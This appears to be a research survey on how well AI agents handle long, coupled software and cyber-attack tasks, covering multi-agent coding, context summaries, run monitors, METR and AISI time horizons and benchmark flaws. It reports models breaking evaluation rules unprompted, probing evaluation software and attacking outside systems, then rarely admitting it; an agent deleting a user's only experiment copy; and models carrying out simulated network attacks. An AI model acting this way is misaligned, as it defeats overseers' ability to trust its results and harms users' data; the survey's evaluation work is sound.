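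Better descriptions raised both arrangements' scores by more than 30 points, but the gap between them hardly changed. The experiment exaggerates the gap because Chacón Sartori told one of the two agents always to store data in lists and the other always to use dictionaries, and only the single agent could see the code that set up the data. The model, Claude Sonnet 4, was also more than a year older than today's best models.

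In a further experiment, he gave the two incompatible halves to a third agent to combine. With the full description, its code passed 88.9% of the tests, the same as a single agent working alone. Adding a list of the conflicts between the halves did not raise the score. The experiment shows that knowing what two parts should do is much more useful than knowing where they clash. The interface lists that raised scores in *Lolbench* also support this. The experiment doesn't show that a good description rescues bad parts, because the combining agent may have rewritten the class from the description.

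Outside tests help even more. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents 155 tasks in which two developers separately request changes to the same repository. In 85 tasks, the requests compete for the same piece of code, although a careful programmer can satisfy both. In the other 70, the two changes have to share an interface. Opus 4.8 attempted 85 of the 155 tasks, a mix of both kinds. When one agent received both requests, it satisfied both in 62% of the competing tasks and 86% of the shared-interface tasks. When the agent could also run the hidden tests, those rates rose to 98% and 100%, and it used fewer tokens.

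As in *FeatureBench*, the tests supplied in advance also decided the score, which gave an advantage to runs that had them. Without tests, 92% of the single agent's failures were code that looked like it worked but put the logic in the wrong place or returned something other than what the tests required. A developer who can state those requirements as tests in advance gives the agent the same advantage and removes most of these failures.

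### Summaries and notes

When the record of a run grows too long, the scaffold must shorten it. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) divides the methods into rewriting the history as a summary, deleting parts of it, and moving information out of the context, either into files or to other agents that report back only their results. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, three widely used coding scaffolds, summarise by default, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). Deleting the output of old commands works about as well as summarising.

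Simple deletion can match a summary written by a language model, which suggests that summaries lose information too. According to *CliffCompaction* (2026), when a summary gets most things right, the model treats it as complete and does not reopen the original files. For example, a summary of the shop's work might say that the agent added a country field to the token. The agent would then carry on without rereading the login service, where it could have seen that the field contains NL. *CliffCompaction* proposes keeping recent text word for word and discarding older text entirely after two rounds of shortening, which preserves exact wording but sacrifices long memory.

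The timing of summaries also matters. A scaffold that summarises only when the context is nearly full leaves the model working with outdated text in its context for many steps. Summarising at fixed intervals may interrupt the agent halfway through a subtask and delete information it needs next. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Codex shows users a warning that long conversations and repeated summaries can make the model less accurate.

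Summaries can support long runs, as they may have in AISI's cyber tests, but only by helping an agent keep what it has found. They are also likely to preserve false beliefs, with more confident wording.

### Monitors

Because decisive errors happen early but only become visible later, a second model that watches a run might catch them in time. Zhao and colleagues tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening steps of 600 runs, half of which later failed, and judge whether each run was already beyond recovery.

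When the monitor raised an alarm it was right 82% of the time, but it caught few of the lost runs. It found 18.2% of them when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. Adding the requirements raised its detection rate for errors where the agent had ignored a requirement from 3% to 22%. It flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before they became irreversible. A monitor like this can do little to rescue a run in progress, but it could still save money by ending hopeless runs early and leaving tokens for a fresh attempt.

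Stronger models also struggle to identify where a finished run went wrong. The best of the six that Rahman and colleagues tested found the exact first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed command-line runs. GPT-5.5 detected 82% of the failed software runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 missed two-thirds of the failures.

Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on their human labels. It located first mistakes better than the large models did. They used it to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. On the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, its choices succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Opus 4.6. On 500 software bugs the gain was much smaller, from 75.6% to 78.0%. Scout trained mostly on runs from command-line tasks,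 which may explain the difference.

Running several attempts and selecting one costs several times as much as a single attempt, about five times on Terminal-Bench, and it works only if at least one attempt succeeded. On the largest jobs in *SWE-Nexus*, agents tended to fail the same tasks every time, which often left no successful attempt to select.

### Several agents at once

Splitting a job between agents keeps each one's context short and can finish the work sooner, but the agents must agree on an interface between them. Mediratta and colleagues measured this downside by giving the same pairs of requests to one agent or to two. The results below are for Opus 4.8, with token use shown relative to one agent that has both requests.

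| Arrangement | Competing requests, solved | Token cost | Shared interface, solved | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Two agents, four alternating turns | 50% | 1.88 | 80% | 1.49 |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Two agents at once, exchanging messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
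| Two agents at once, told to agree each change first | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |

Two agents working at the same time used more tokens than one and solved far fewer tasks. On competing requests, they used 1.17 times as many tokens and solved 16% of tasks, compared with 62% for one agent, so they used about 4.5 times as many tokens per solved task. When the requests shared an interface, they used about 1.7 times as many per solved task. Six other pairings of scaffold and model showed the same drop in success.

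In 58% of the parallel failures on competing requests, each agent's change passed its own tests, but no way of combining the two changes passed both sets. When the changes had to share an interface, in 53% of failures they merged without a git conflict but then broke because they didn't match on a name, an input or the structure of some data. Access to tests helped pairs of agents much less than single agents. Even when each agent could run the tests for its own half, pairs solved only 38% of the competing tasks.

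Messages helped little because the agents had trouble acting on them. They discussed the right subjects, but they read messages late or each left the merging to the other. *AECP* (2026) describes similar failures in an earlier benchmark of paired agents, where one agent ignored changes its partner had announced or failed to make a change its partner was counting on. Working in turns avoided most of these failures, since the second agent could read what the first had done. But when the second agent was also shown the history of those edits, it overwrote its partner's work in 30% of handovers instead of 15%, often because it mistook the edits for faulty attempts at its own task.

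These tasks make teamwork look worse than it usually is, because Mediratta and colleagues kept only pairs of requests that interact. Unrelated changes can safely be made in parallel. Mediratta and colleagues also point out that a company with thousands of developers can't pass every request through one agent, so parallel work on shared code will happen even if it is inefficient.

In larger teams, much depends on how the work is divided. In *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (July 2026), researchers at Tsinghua University and Zhongguancun Laboratory organised teams of agents in ten different ways and had them build ten web applications from scratch, including a messaging app and an online shop. An automatic grader tested each finished application and listed its faults, and the team had up to three rounds to fix them.

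For the same model and project, how the team was organised could change the score by more than 30 points. On the messaging app, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 89.9 out of 100 when agents worked in a fixed sequence from design to testing, and 43.0 when they worked separately and reviewed one another's changes afterwards. Averaged over all projects and the three models that attempted every one, teams did best when one agent turned the requirements into tests before the others wrote code, or when agents rotated through the roles. Both arrangements scored 83.3, ten points above teams that relied on late review. According to the paper, heavy management degrades performance, but teams with a project manager had the best average on at least two of the ten projects.

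Costs varied even more than scores. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85 on the messaging app under two setups, but the run cost $191 when each agent specialised in one layer of the software and $988 when agents chose their own tasks. Because parts of the application depended on each other, a broken early step such as logging in prevented the grader from testing up to 14 later features in one run. Failures of this kind appeared in 39% of runs. Some repairs broke other features. One team fixed profile editing in its last round but damaged search, messages and group chats, and its score fell from 80.9 to 66.0.

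The main comparison has no single-agent baseline, so it can show which teams are better than others but not whether any team was worth using. Together with Mediratta and colleagues' results, it suggests that extra agents aren't worth adding when the parts must share an unsettled interface and one agent could hold the whole job in its context. They are more likely to be worthwhile when someone has settled the interface first, the parts are separate, or finishing early is worth the extra tokens.

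### A proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, after working on it with Claude for about six weeks. The proof is 17 million lines long, probably more than all the code people had ever written in its language, Lean, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The lines fill 175,187 files that depend on one another, and a single false step could invalidate the whole proof. Judging by *Lolbench*, where the average change covers 65 files, an AI system should have had no chance of producing it.

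A computer can check every part of an argument written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small program, tests each deduction against fixed rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

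A proof in Lean consists of many smaller results, or lemmas, each with a statement and an argument for it. Once Lean's proof checker, the kernel, accepts the argument, any other proof can use the statement without looking at how the argument works. The statement is therefore a complete interface in Parnas's sense, with no unwritten assumptions behind it. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, said that mathematicians have to trust only the checker, not the automation that produces a proof (de Moura, 2025).

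If a checker rejects every failed attempt and the agent can keep retrying, a longer job takes more attempts but is no more likely to end in failure. Suppose each attempt at a part succeeds with probability p. Each part then takes 1/p attempts on average, so n parts take about n/p. Without a checker, the chance that all n parts are right is pⁿ. If each file in Alpöge's proof were one part and half of all attempts failed, the job would take about 350,000 attempts with a checker. Without one, the agent would need to make a mistake in no more than one file in 250,000 to have an even chance of a valid proof.

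The checker has to be nearly perfect at this scale. An error rate of 0.1%, which is good enough for most 100-step jobs, would leave about 175 faulty files in the proof.

This calculation simplifies real proofs, because trying again doesn't help when a lemma is false. Lean will reject every attempted proof, so the agent has to change the statement and repair any proofs that this breaks, which Lean identifies. Checking proofs also doesn't determine which strategy to pursue. Alpöge directed the search toward a promising approach, and Claude overtook him in the later stages.

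The checkers also had to confirm that Alpöge and Claude had proved the right statement. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched the final theorem with the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that others confirmed that all the files compiled and that the proof relied on no unproved assumptions. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release.

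Hobbyists who try to recover source code from finished video games have a similar advantage, because the game is a complete and correct example of the answer, like the copy of gotree in MirrorCode. This work used to take teams of volunteers years. AI agents suit it, TechSpot reported in October 2026 in *Decompilation on Steroids*, because a computer can compare the result with the original. An agent can rebuild one function, compile it, compare it with the same part of the original, and try again if the two differ.

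### Why most engineering lacks such a checker

Few software requirements can be stated as fully in one sentence as the Riemann hypothesis, whose meaning has not changed since 1859. "Customers must be able to log in" sounds just as simple, but it covers the phones that still hold old tokens, the second country, and the scanners that have sent empty signatures for years. Somebody would have to write all of this down before a computer could check the shop's new gateway as strictly as Lean checks a lemma. Writing it down is most of the difficulty, because the people who know about the scanners may not know that this detail matters.

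Ordinary tests check examples, while Lean checks a statement for every case it covers. An agent can pass every test and still be wrong, as with the layout engine in *Multi-step SWE*. Developers can prove programs correct in Lean too, but they would have to state what each program should do and update that statement whenever the requirements changed. A mathematical proof only has to be valid, but a program must usually also be fast enough and easy to change, which a proof of correct output would not show. Alpöge's proof is valid even though he admits he doesn't yet understand every argument in it, but a company that had to extend 17 million lines of code that nobody understood would be in a much worse position.

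Checking can also delay the work. In September, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and his collaborators announced results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They published three with Lean proofs but held back a fourth because its verification had not finished, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science.

A check of the final result can miss damage done during the run. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in the runs they audited. Three-quarters of these actions were irreversible, and some were in runs that counted as solved. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project, so it deleted the largest folder it could find. The build then succeeded and the run passed, but the folder had held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks.

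## How fast is the limit moving, and how far can the scores be trusted?

In March 2025, the best AI agents completed about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. By November 2026, public models had reached task lengths of up to 27 hours, on a new, harder set of tasks whose answers a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that task length doubles about every 3.6 months, which would make it ten times greater in a year.

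These lengths are time horizons, measured in human working time. METR chooses the tasks, times people on them, sets limits on the agents and writes the tests, and each of these steps can raise or lower the result.

### From attempts to hours

METR starts with tasks that a program can score and records how long skilled people take to do them. For its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it used two existing collections of software and research tasks and 66 new short tasks. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a falling curve to its successes and failures. The curve gives the model's success rate on a task of length t as 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where h is again the length of task that the model completes half the time and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives an 80% success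 rate.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon, which fits a b of about 1. On that curve, the model would complete a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon about 9% of the time, while Ord's half-life rule gives 0.1%. So the choice of curve matters for very long tasks as well as for very high reliability.

An agent with a 27-hour horizon fails half of its attempts at tasks that take people 27 hours, so a company can't safely hand over every job shorter than that. The agent itself usually finishes much faster than a person would, as METR (2026) explained in a January note on common misreadings.

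The curve has only two parameters, so results at one end affect the estimate at the other. Improving on the longest tasks flattens a model's curve, which can lower its 80% horizon even if the model does as well as before on short tasks. METR doesn't estimate 99% horizons because that would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. The best-known measure of progress therefore doesn't cover the success rates needed for a job with a hundred dependent steps.

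The critique *How to game the METR plot* argues that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the curve, because any model that solves one more task will land on the trend. That seems too strong, since a model still has to solve longer tasks than its predecessors to move the trend. But when only a few long tasks are left, solving one of them can shift the horizon by hours.

### Wide margins and a steady trend

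METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. For Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The intervals widened because the models were failing too few tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) also describes this problem. When a model solves nearly every task, the length at which it would fail half the time is beyond the longest tasks in the test, so the fitted curve extrapolates it from a few failures.

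Long tasks also take a lot of work to time. In the larger task set METR (2026) released in January, only five of the 31 long tasks had human times that were measured rather than estimated. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work.

Some errors change the horizons without changing the trend. If the people METR timed all took a quarter longer than they should have, every horizon would be a quarter too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. METR lists several choices with effects of roughly this size, such as which average to use when two people finish the same task. It also acknowledges that top engineers would be faster than the people it hired. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the group was very small and drawn from METR's own peers. This is a fair objection to the length of the horizons, but it would undermine the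 trend only if the error grew with task length. That is possible, because nobody timed most of the long tasks.

Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. After Opus 4.6 she called that much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although it comes from different tasks. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months is one doubling every 4.2 months, which is slower than one every 3.6 months. The pace may have picked up recently, or the new tasks may have lowered the latest figure. Both rates are much faster than the doubling every seven months that METR estimated in its 2025 paper.

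### A cyber series that ran out of tasks

AISI uses the same method for hacking skills. Its tasks are self-contained exercises in which an agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It focuses on an 80% success rate and allows 2.5 million tokens per task. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

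In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly six times a year. Leaving out any single model moved the February figure only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did far better than either trend predicted, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

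It is unclear how much better Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are, because the set has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. AISI can't tell whether these results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

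For comparison, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software data. The agreement is reassuring, but the two organisations use similar methods and test many of the same models, so it is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be.

### What a token limit hides

AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which makes models look weaker than they are. That many tokens would cost about 50 cents at the price AISI paid in its tests of larger budgets, and few people who wanted a result would stop there. But without the limit, the newest models solve so many tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

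The fixed limit probably also makes growth look slower than it is, because it holds back the newest models most. The models that make good use of larger budgets are mostly those released since November 2025.

More tokens help an agent that is still making progress, but not all software tests show this effect, because agents often declare the work finished long before they reach their limits.

### Hours of work and interacting parts

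An hour-long task can have many interacting parts or none. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, so a person or agent can start them without knowing an existing codebase. Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences from real work: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes are rarely penalized. The tasks lack most of what made the shop's login token difficult. A model could therefore gain many hours of horizon while improving little at tightly coupled work.

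The type of task also matters more than its length. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, reports that the company's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a training run, 35% at launching one, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Monitoring a run is mostly reading, whereas serving code has to fit many other components. This is the pattern one would expect if coupling were the main difficulty, though OpenAI didn't measure coupling.

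A job's length also depends on who does it. An engineer who has worked at the shop for years might change the token format in an hour, while a skilled outsider might need two days, mostly to find out which programs read the token. METR times people with little prior knowledge of the task, so its estimates are closer to the outsider's time.

This may explain much of the gap between METR's figures and those from inside AI companies. According to OpenAI, its agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to each month's two figures gives a 50% success rate on tasks of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling about every five months. The October length is a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. Naam, in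 *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that estimates of the gap between a generally skilled programmer and an expert in the field run as high as tenfold, which would account for most of that twelvefold difference.

Naam is more concerned with the 80% horizons. Naam calculates that these are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, which is 33 and 41 times shorter than benchmarks would suggest. The benchmark estimates are themselves extrapolated from a general index of ability, and Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. Even so, a tenfold difference between experts and outsiders would still leave the horizons three or four times shorter than benchmarks would suggest.

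Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts had predicted. On the rough curve through OpenAI's two figures, the 80% point also grows slowly, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, while the 50% point more than doubles. These 80% points are extrapolated to tasks far shorter than those used to draw the curve, so they are weak evidence by themselves. But if both findings are right, agents have become much better at long tasks they used to fail and hardly more dependable on short ones. Dependability on short tasks matters more in a job with many linked parts.

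### Remembered answers and broken rules

Models can score well on a test because they have seen the answers. Researchers who examined SWE-bench, the standard set of bug fixes, found signs that models remembered which files to edit. Agents in *Lolbench* lost the most ground on finding the right files, so an old benchmark may overstate their ability where they are weakest. Some testers check for memorization, as Epoch AI did with MirrorCode. After GPT-6 Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, OpenAI repeated the measurement on vulnerabilities from the previous three months, which the model was much less likely to have seen in training (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the result). METR also points out that companies train models on large numbers of tasks that a program can score, so any test of that kind resembles the training and will tend to overstate performance on work that is harder to score.

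Models also break the rules of a test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI examined cyber runs by five models and found rule-breaking in all five, though it had not prompted any of them to cheat.

| Model | Runs with rule-breaking |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
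| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The models searched online for solutions, attacked systems outside the target, and probed the evaluation software for answers. In one case, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

If all of these runs had turned a failure into a success, the cheating would have added 14 points to GPT-5.4's score and about eight to Mythos Preview's. The real effect is probably smaller, because some attempts to cheat failed and the models would have solved some of the tasks anyway. But AISI used a language model to look for rule-breaking and thinks this search may have missed cases. Cheating could also affect a time horizon more than a score, because one stolen answer among six long tasks can change the estimate a lot. The Decoder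 reports that cheating heavily compromised METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of the cases. Their written reasoning was little more helpful. Opus 4.7 left none in 87% of its cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cases.

### Tests that reject good work and accept bad work

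Most coding benchmarks check an agent's work against one known solution, using tests written by the developers who fixed the original bug. Those tests may assume that certain functions exist under certain names. In *Position*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent can therefore fix the problem with a different design and still fail. They don't estimate how often this happens. It should lower strong models' scores most, since they produce the most correct solutions that the tests could reject. Tests of external behaviour, such as those in *Lolbench*, largely avoid the problem.

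Weak tests, by contrast, inflate scores. Gorinova and colleagues cite a 2025 study of SWE-bench in which 7.8% of the solutions counted as correct failed the developers' own tests, and 29.6% behaved differently from the developers' solution. A difference in behaviour isn't always a fault, so it is safer to correct by 7.8%, which would lower a score of 70% to about 65%. An earlier study found that the bug report gave away the solution in about a third of cases.

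All-or-nothing scoring hides work that is partly right, as the partial credit in *OSWORLD 2.0* showed. Whether this is misleading depends on who is relying on the score. If two of the shop's three edits are correct, a developer who plans to finish the job can use them, but they don't help a customer who still can't log in.

Strict scoring can also make steady progress look sudden. If a task has ten independent parts that must all be done correctly, and an agent's success rate on each part improves from 80% to 90%, its score on whole tasks rises from 11% to 35%. An agent that scores near zero may therefore be close to being useful.

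Changing the scaffold can move a score as much as switching to a new model. On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% with Claude Code and 79.8% with ForgeCode. Some builders may have tuned their scaffolds to these public tasks, in which case part of the 22-point gap would disappear on other work. Still, if a model does poorly when a company tests it with one scaffold, the scaffold may be the reason.

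### Work that passes but isn't good enough

An agent can pass every test and still leave the code worse. It may copy a function it should have reused, or connect two modules the developers deliberately kept apart. Either mistake makes the next change harder, as happened in *Multi-step SWE* when agents had to build on their own work. Gorinova and colleagues want benchmarks to check rules that every good solution should follow, such as reusing existing code and keeping dependencies between modules in order. They admit that nobody yet knows how to write such rules so that a program can check them but they don't dictate the solution.

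They also cite data on 456,000 changes that agents proposed to 61,000 real repositories. Maintainers accepted between 35% and 64% of them, while the best scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the bug fixes, were above 70%. The comparison is rough, because maintainers turn down changes for many reasons, including lack of time. But people who use agents at work report a similar gap, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work which looks finished can need substantial correction.

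In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its staff do and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. This gap means that the benchmarks don't measure something employers would notice. No model met the standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch AI's standards aren't everyone's, and many employers would be glad of contractor-level work.

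In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. METR saw a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI ability. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Kinniment and colleagues report progress on tasks that are hard to score, so this weakness may shrink too.

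The models in Epoch AI's trial also preferred their own output to better work by people. When a model with this preference reviews another agent's code, it may approve the same mistakes it would have made.

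## Can agents carry out a whole network attack in a test network?

AISI's cyber time horizons come from isolated "capture the flag" challenges, which an agent completes by returning a piece of text (the flag) hidden in the target system. If the target were the online shop, a challenge might contain only the gateway, and an agent could solve it without learning that the shop has a login service or a customer database.

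A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people test attacks and defences. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, experts build the institute's ranges by arranging computers, services and weaknesses into a chain of attack steps. A range modelled on the shop would cover the whole route from the gateway to the customer database.

*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that ranges were built because isolated challenges were unrealistic and limited in complexity, and poorly represented defenders' monitoring. Isolated challenges also miss a kind of failure familiar from software engineering. Irregular, a company that tests how well models can attack computer systems, reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models that do well on single hacking tasks commonly fail when they have to put those tasks in order, choose between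 branches of an attack or repair their own errors.

### Ten networks and a command line

In early 2025, models could hardly begin an attack on a network of this kind. Singer, Jain and colleagues (2025) built ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers for *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*. One reproduced the layout and weaknesses of the network at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, using a public report of its data breach. Another was based on the attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel. The goal in nine of the networks was to copy out all the critical data. In the Colonial Pipeline network, it was to reach the computers that control physical equipment.

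Three language models each got a command line on an attacking computer, with all the necessary tools installed, and made five attempts at each network. Only one of the 150 attempts achieved any part of its goal. In that attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied one of 25 files. The researchers also tried PentestGPT, which suggests commands for a person to type, but it achieved nothing in any network.

Singer and colleagues drew each network as a graph to see where the attempts failed. The points are states that an attacker can reach, such as control of a particular computer, and the lines are the actions that lead from one state to another. The Equifax network has 246 states. Across all ten networks, no model reached more than about 30% of the states, and some reached 1%. The models often issued commands that could not have led to a new state, such as attacks on weaknesses that the target didn't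 have. When they chose a useful action, they often got the details of the command wrong.

Even a much better agent would rarely complete the whole attack in such a network, because errors accumulate. An agent that got each of 246 steps right 99% of the time and never repaired a mistake would finish about 8% of the time, but it would collect many files along the way. The models of early 2025 collected almost none, so they were already struggling with individual steps.

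Singer and colleagues then put a layer of software called Incalmo between the model and the network. The model picks a high-level action, such as scanning a network or copying data, and Incalmo turns it into working commands and reports the result. Incalmo also records what the attacker has learned about the network and can list actions likely to be useful next. With this help, models achieved at least part of the goal in nine of the ten networks and all of it in five. Small models with Incalmo completed five networks, whereas larger models without it completed none. When the researchers removed the part that turns actions into commands, no model achieved any part of any goal.

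The models could therefore choose a sensible order of attack once Incalmo carried out each action correctly and recorded the results. This suggests that reliability and record-keeping were holding them back. However, Incalmo contained a lot of human expertise. Its makers wrote the actions, including five ready-made exploits, and tested it on networks they had built themselves. The file lists and interface specifications in *Lolbench* helped in a similar way, because people who knew the solution had already done some of the work. The study also left out o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, because its safeguards blocked the attacks.

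### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. Taking over the network requires 32 steps. The agent starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could break in from outside. AISI first estimated that the attack would take a human expert 14 hours, and later raised this to about 20. A real operation can take an expert weeks or months, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*.

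AISI published its first results in March 2026 in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 9.8.

The best single attempt in the paper completed 22 of the 32 steps, but AISI estimated that those steps would take an expert only about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. The last ten steps would take an expert around 48 minutes each, compared with 16 minutes each for the first 22, so counting steps makes an unfinished attack look closer to success than it was.

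In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Since three attempts completed all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged just under 18.

A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, an agent could double its rate of complete attacks from 30% to 60% by cutting its error rate per step from about 3.7% to 1.6%. However, with only ten attempts per model, the difference between three and six could be due to chance.

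AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, provides firmer evidence of improvement. In March, the best models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and no attempt got past the third. The first version of Mythos Preview also failed to finish the range, but the newer checkpoint finished it in three of ten attempts. The first version got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so its failure revealed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

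Cooling Tower has less than a quarter as many steps as The Last Ones, yet it was harder for models. If its seven steps were equally hard and independent, the newer Mythos Preview's 30% success rate would mean a success rate of about 84% per step, far below its 98.4% on The Last Ones. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of how hard an attack is, as the number of lines changed is for a programming task.

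The number of steps completed also doesn't show why an agent stopped. AISI points out that an agent may stall because it lacks the skill for a particular step, or because it can't sustain a plan over a long attack. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, did about as well as Opus 4.6 on isolated tasks at all four levels of difficulty. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. This suggests that a long attack requires something that isolated tasks don't measure, but AISI treats the comparison on ranges as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges.

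### What more tokens buy

On The Last Ones, each tenfold increase in the tokens spent added about the same number of completed steps. AISI saw no sign of levelling off at 100 million tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the steps completed by up to 59%. If Opus 4.6 gained that much, it would have gone from 9.8 steps to 15.6, which is close to the average of 16 that AISI reported in April.

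Using more tokens to finish the attack becomes very expensive. Opus 4.6 completed about six more steps with ten times as many tokens, but was still 16 steps short. If the trend continued, it would need several hundred times as many tokens again. An attempt with 100 million tokens cost roughly $85, so a complete attack would cost tens of thousands of dollars, and probably more because the later steps are harder. Mythos Preview finished the attack within 100 million tokens, so switching to a better model helped more than any reasonable increase in the old model's token budget would have.

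Even a better model can fail a network attack if its token budget is too small. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A test with a limit of 10 million would have given every model a solve rate of zero, including models that can take over the network with a larger budget. The number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found this proportional relationship in 78 isolated hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks.

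Long attacks may need even more tokens than that rule predicts. Mythos Preview solved isolated tasks that would take an expert up to 12 hours with no more than 2.5 million tokens, or about 0.2 million per hour. The Last Ones, which would take an expert 20 hours, needed at least 30 million, or 1.5 million per hour, about seven times as many. Part of the increase probably comes from resending the growing record of earlier work. The rest may come from exploring a network, where an agent has to check many computers that turn out to be useless. The estimates of human time are too rough for the exact ratio to be reliable.

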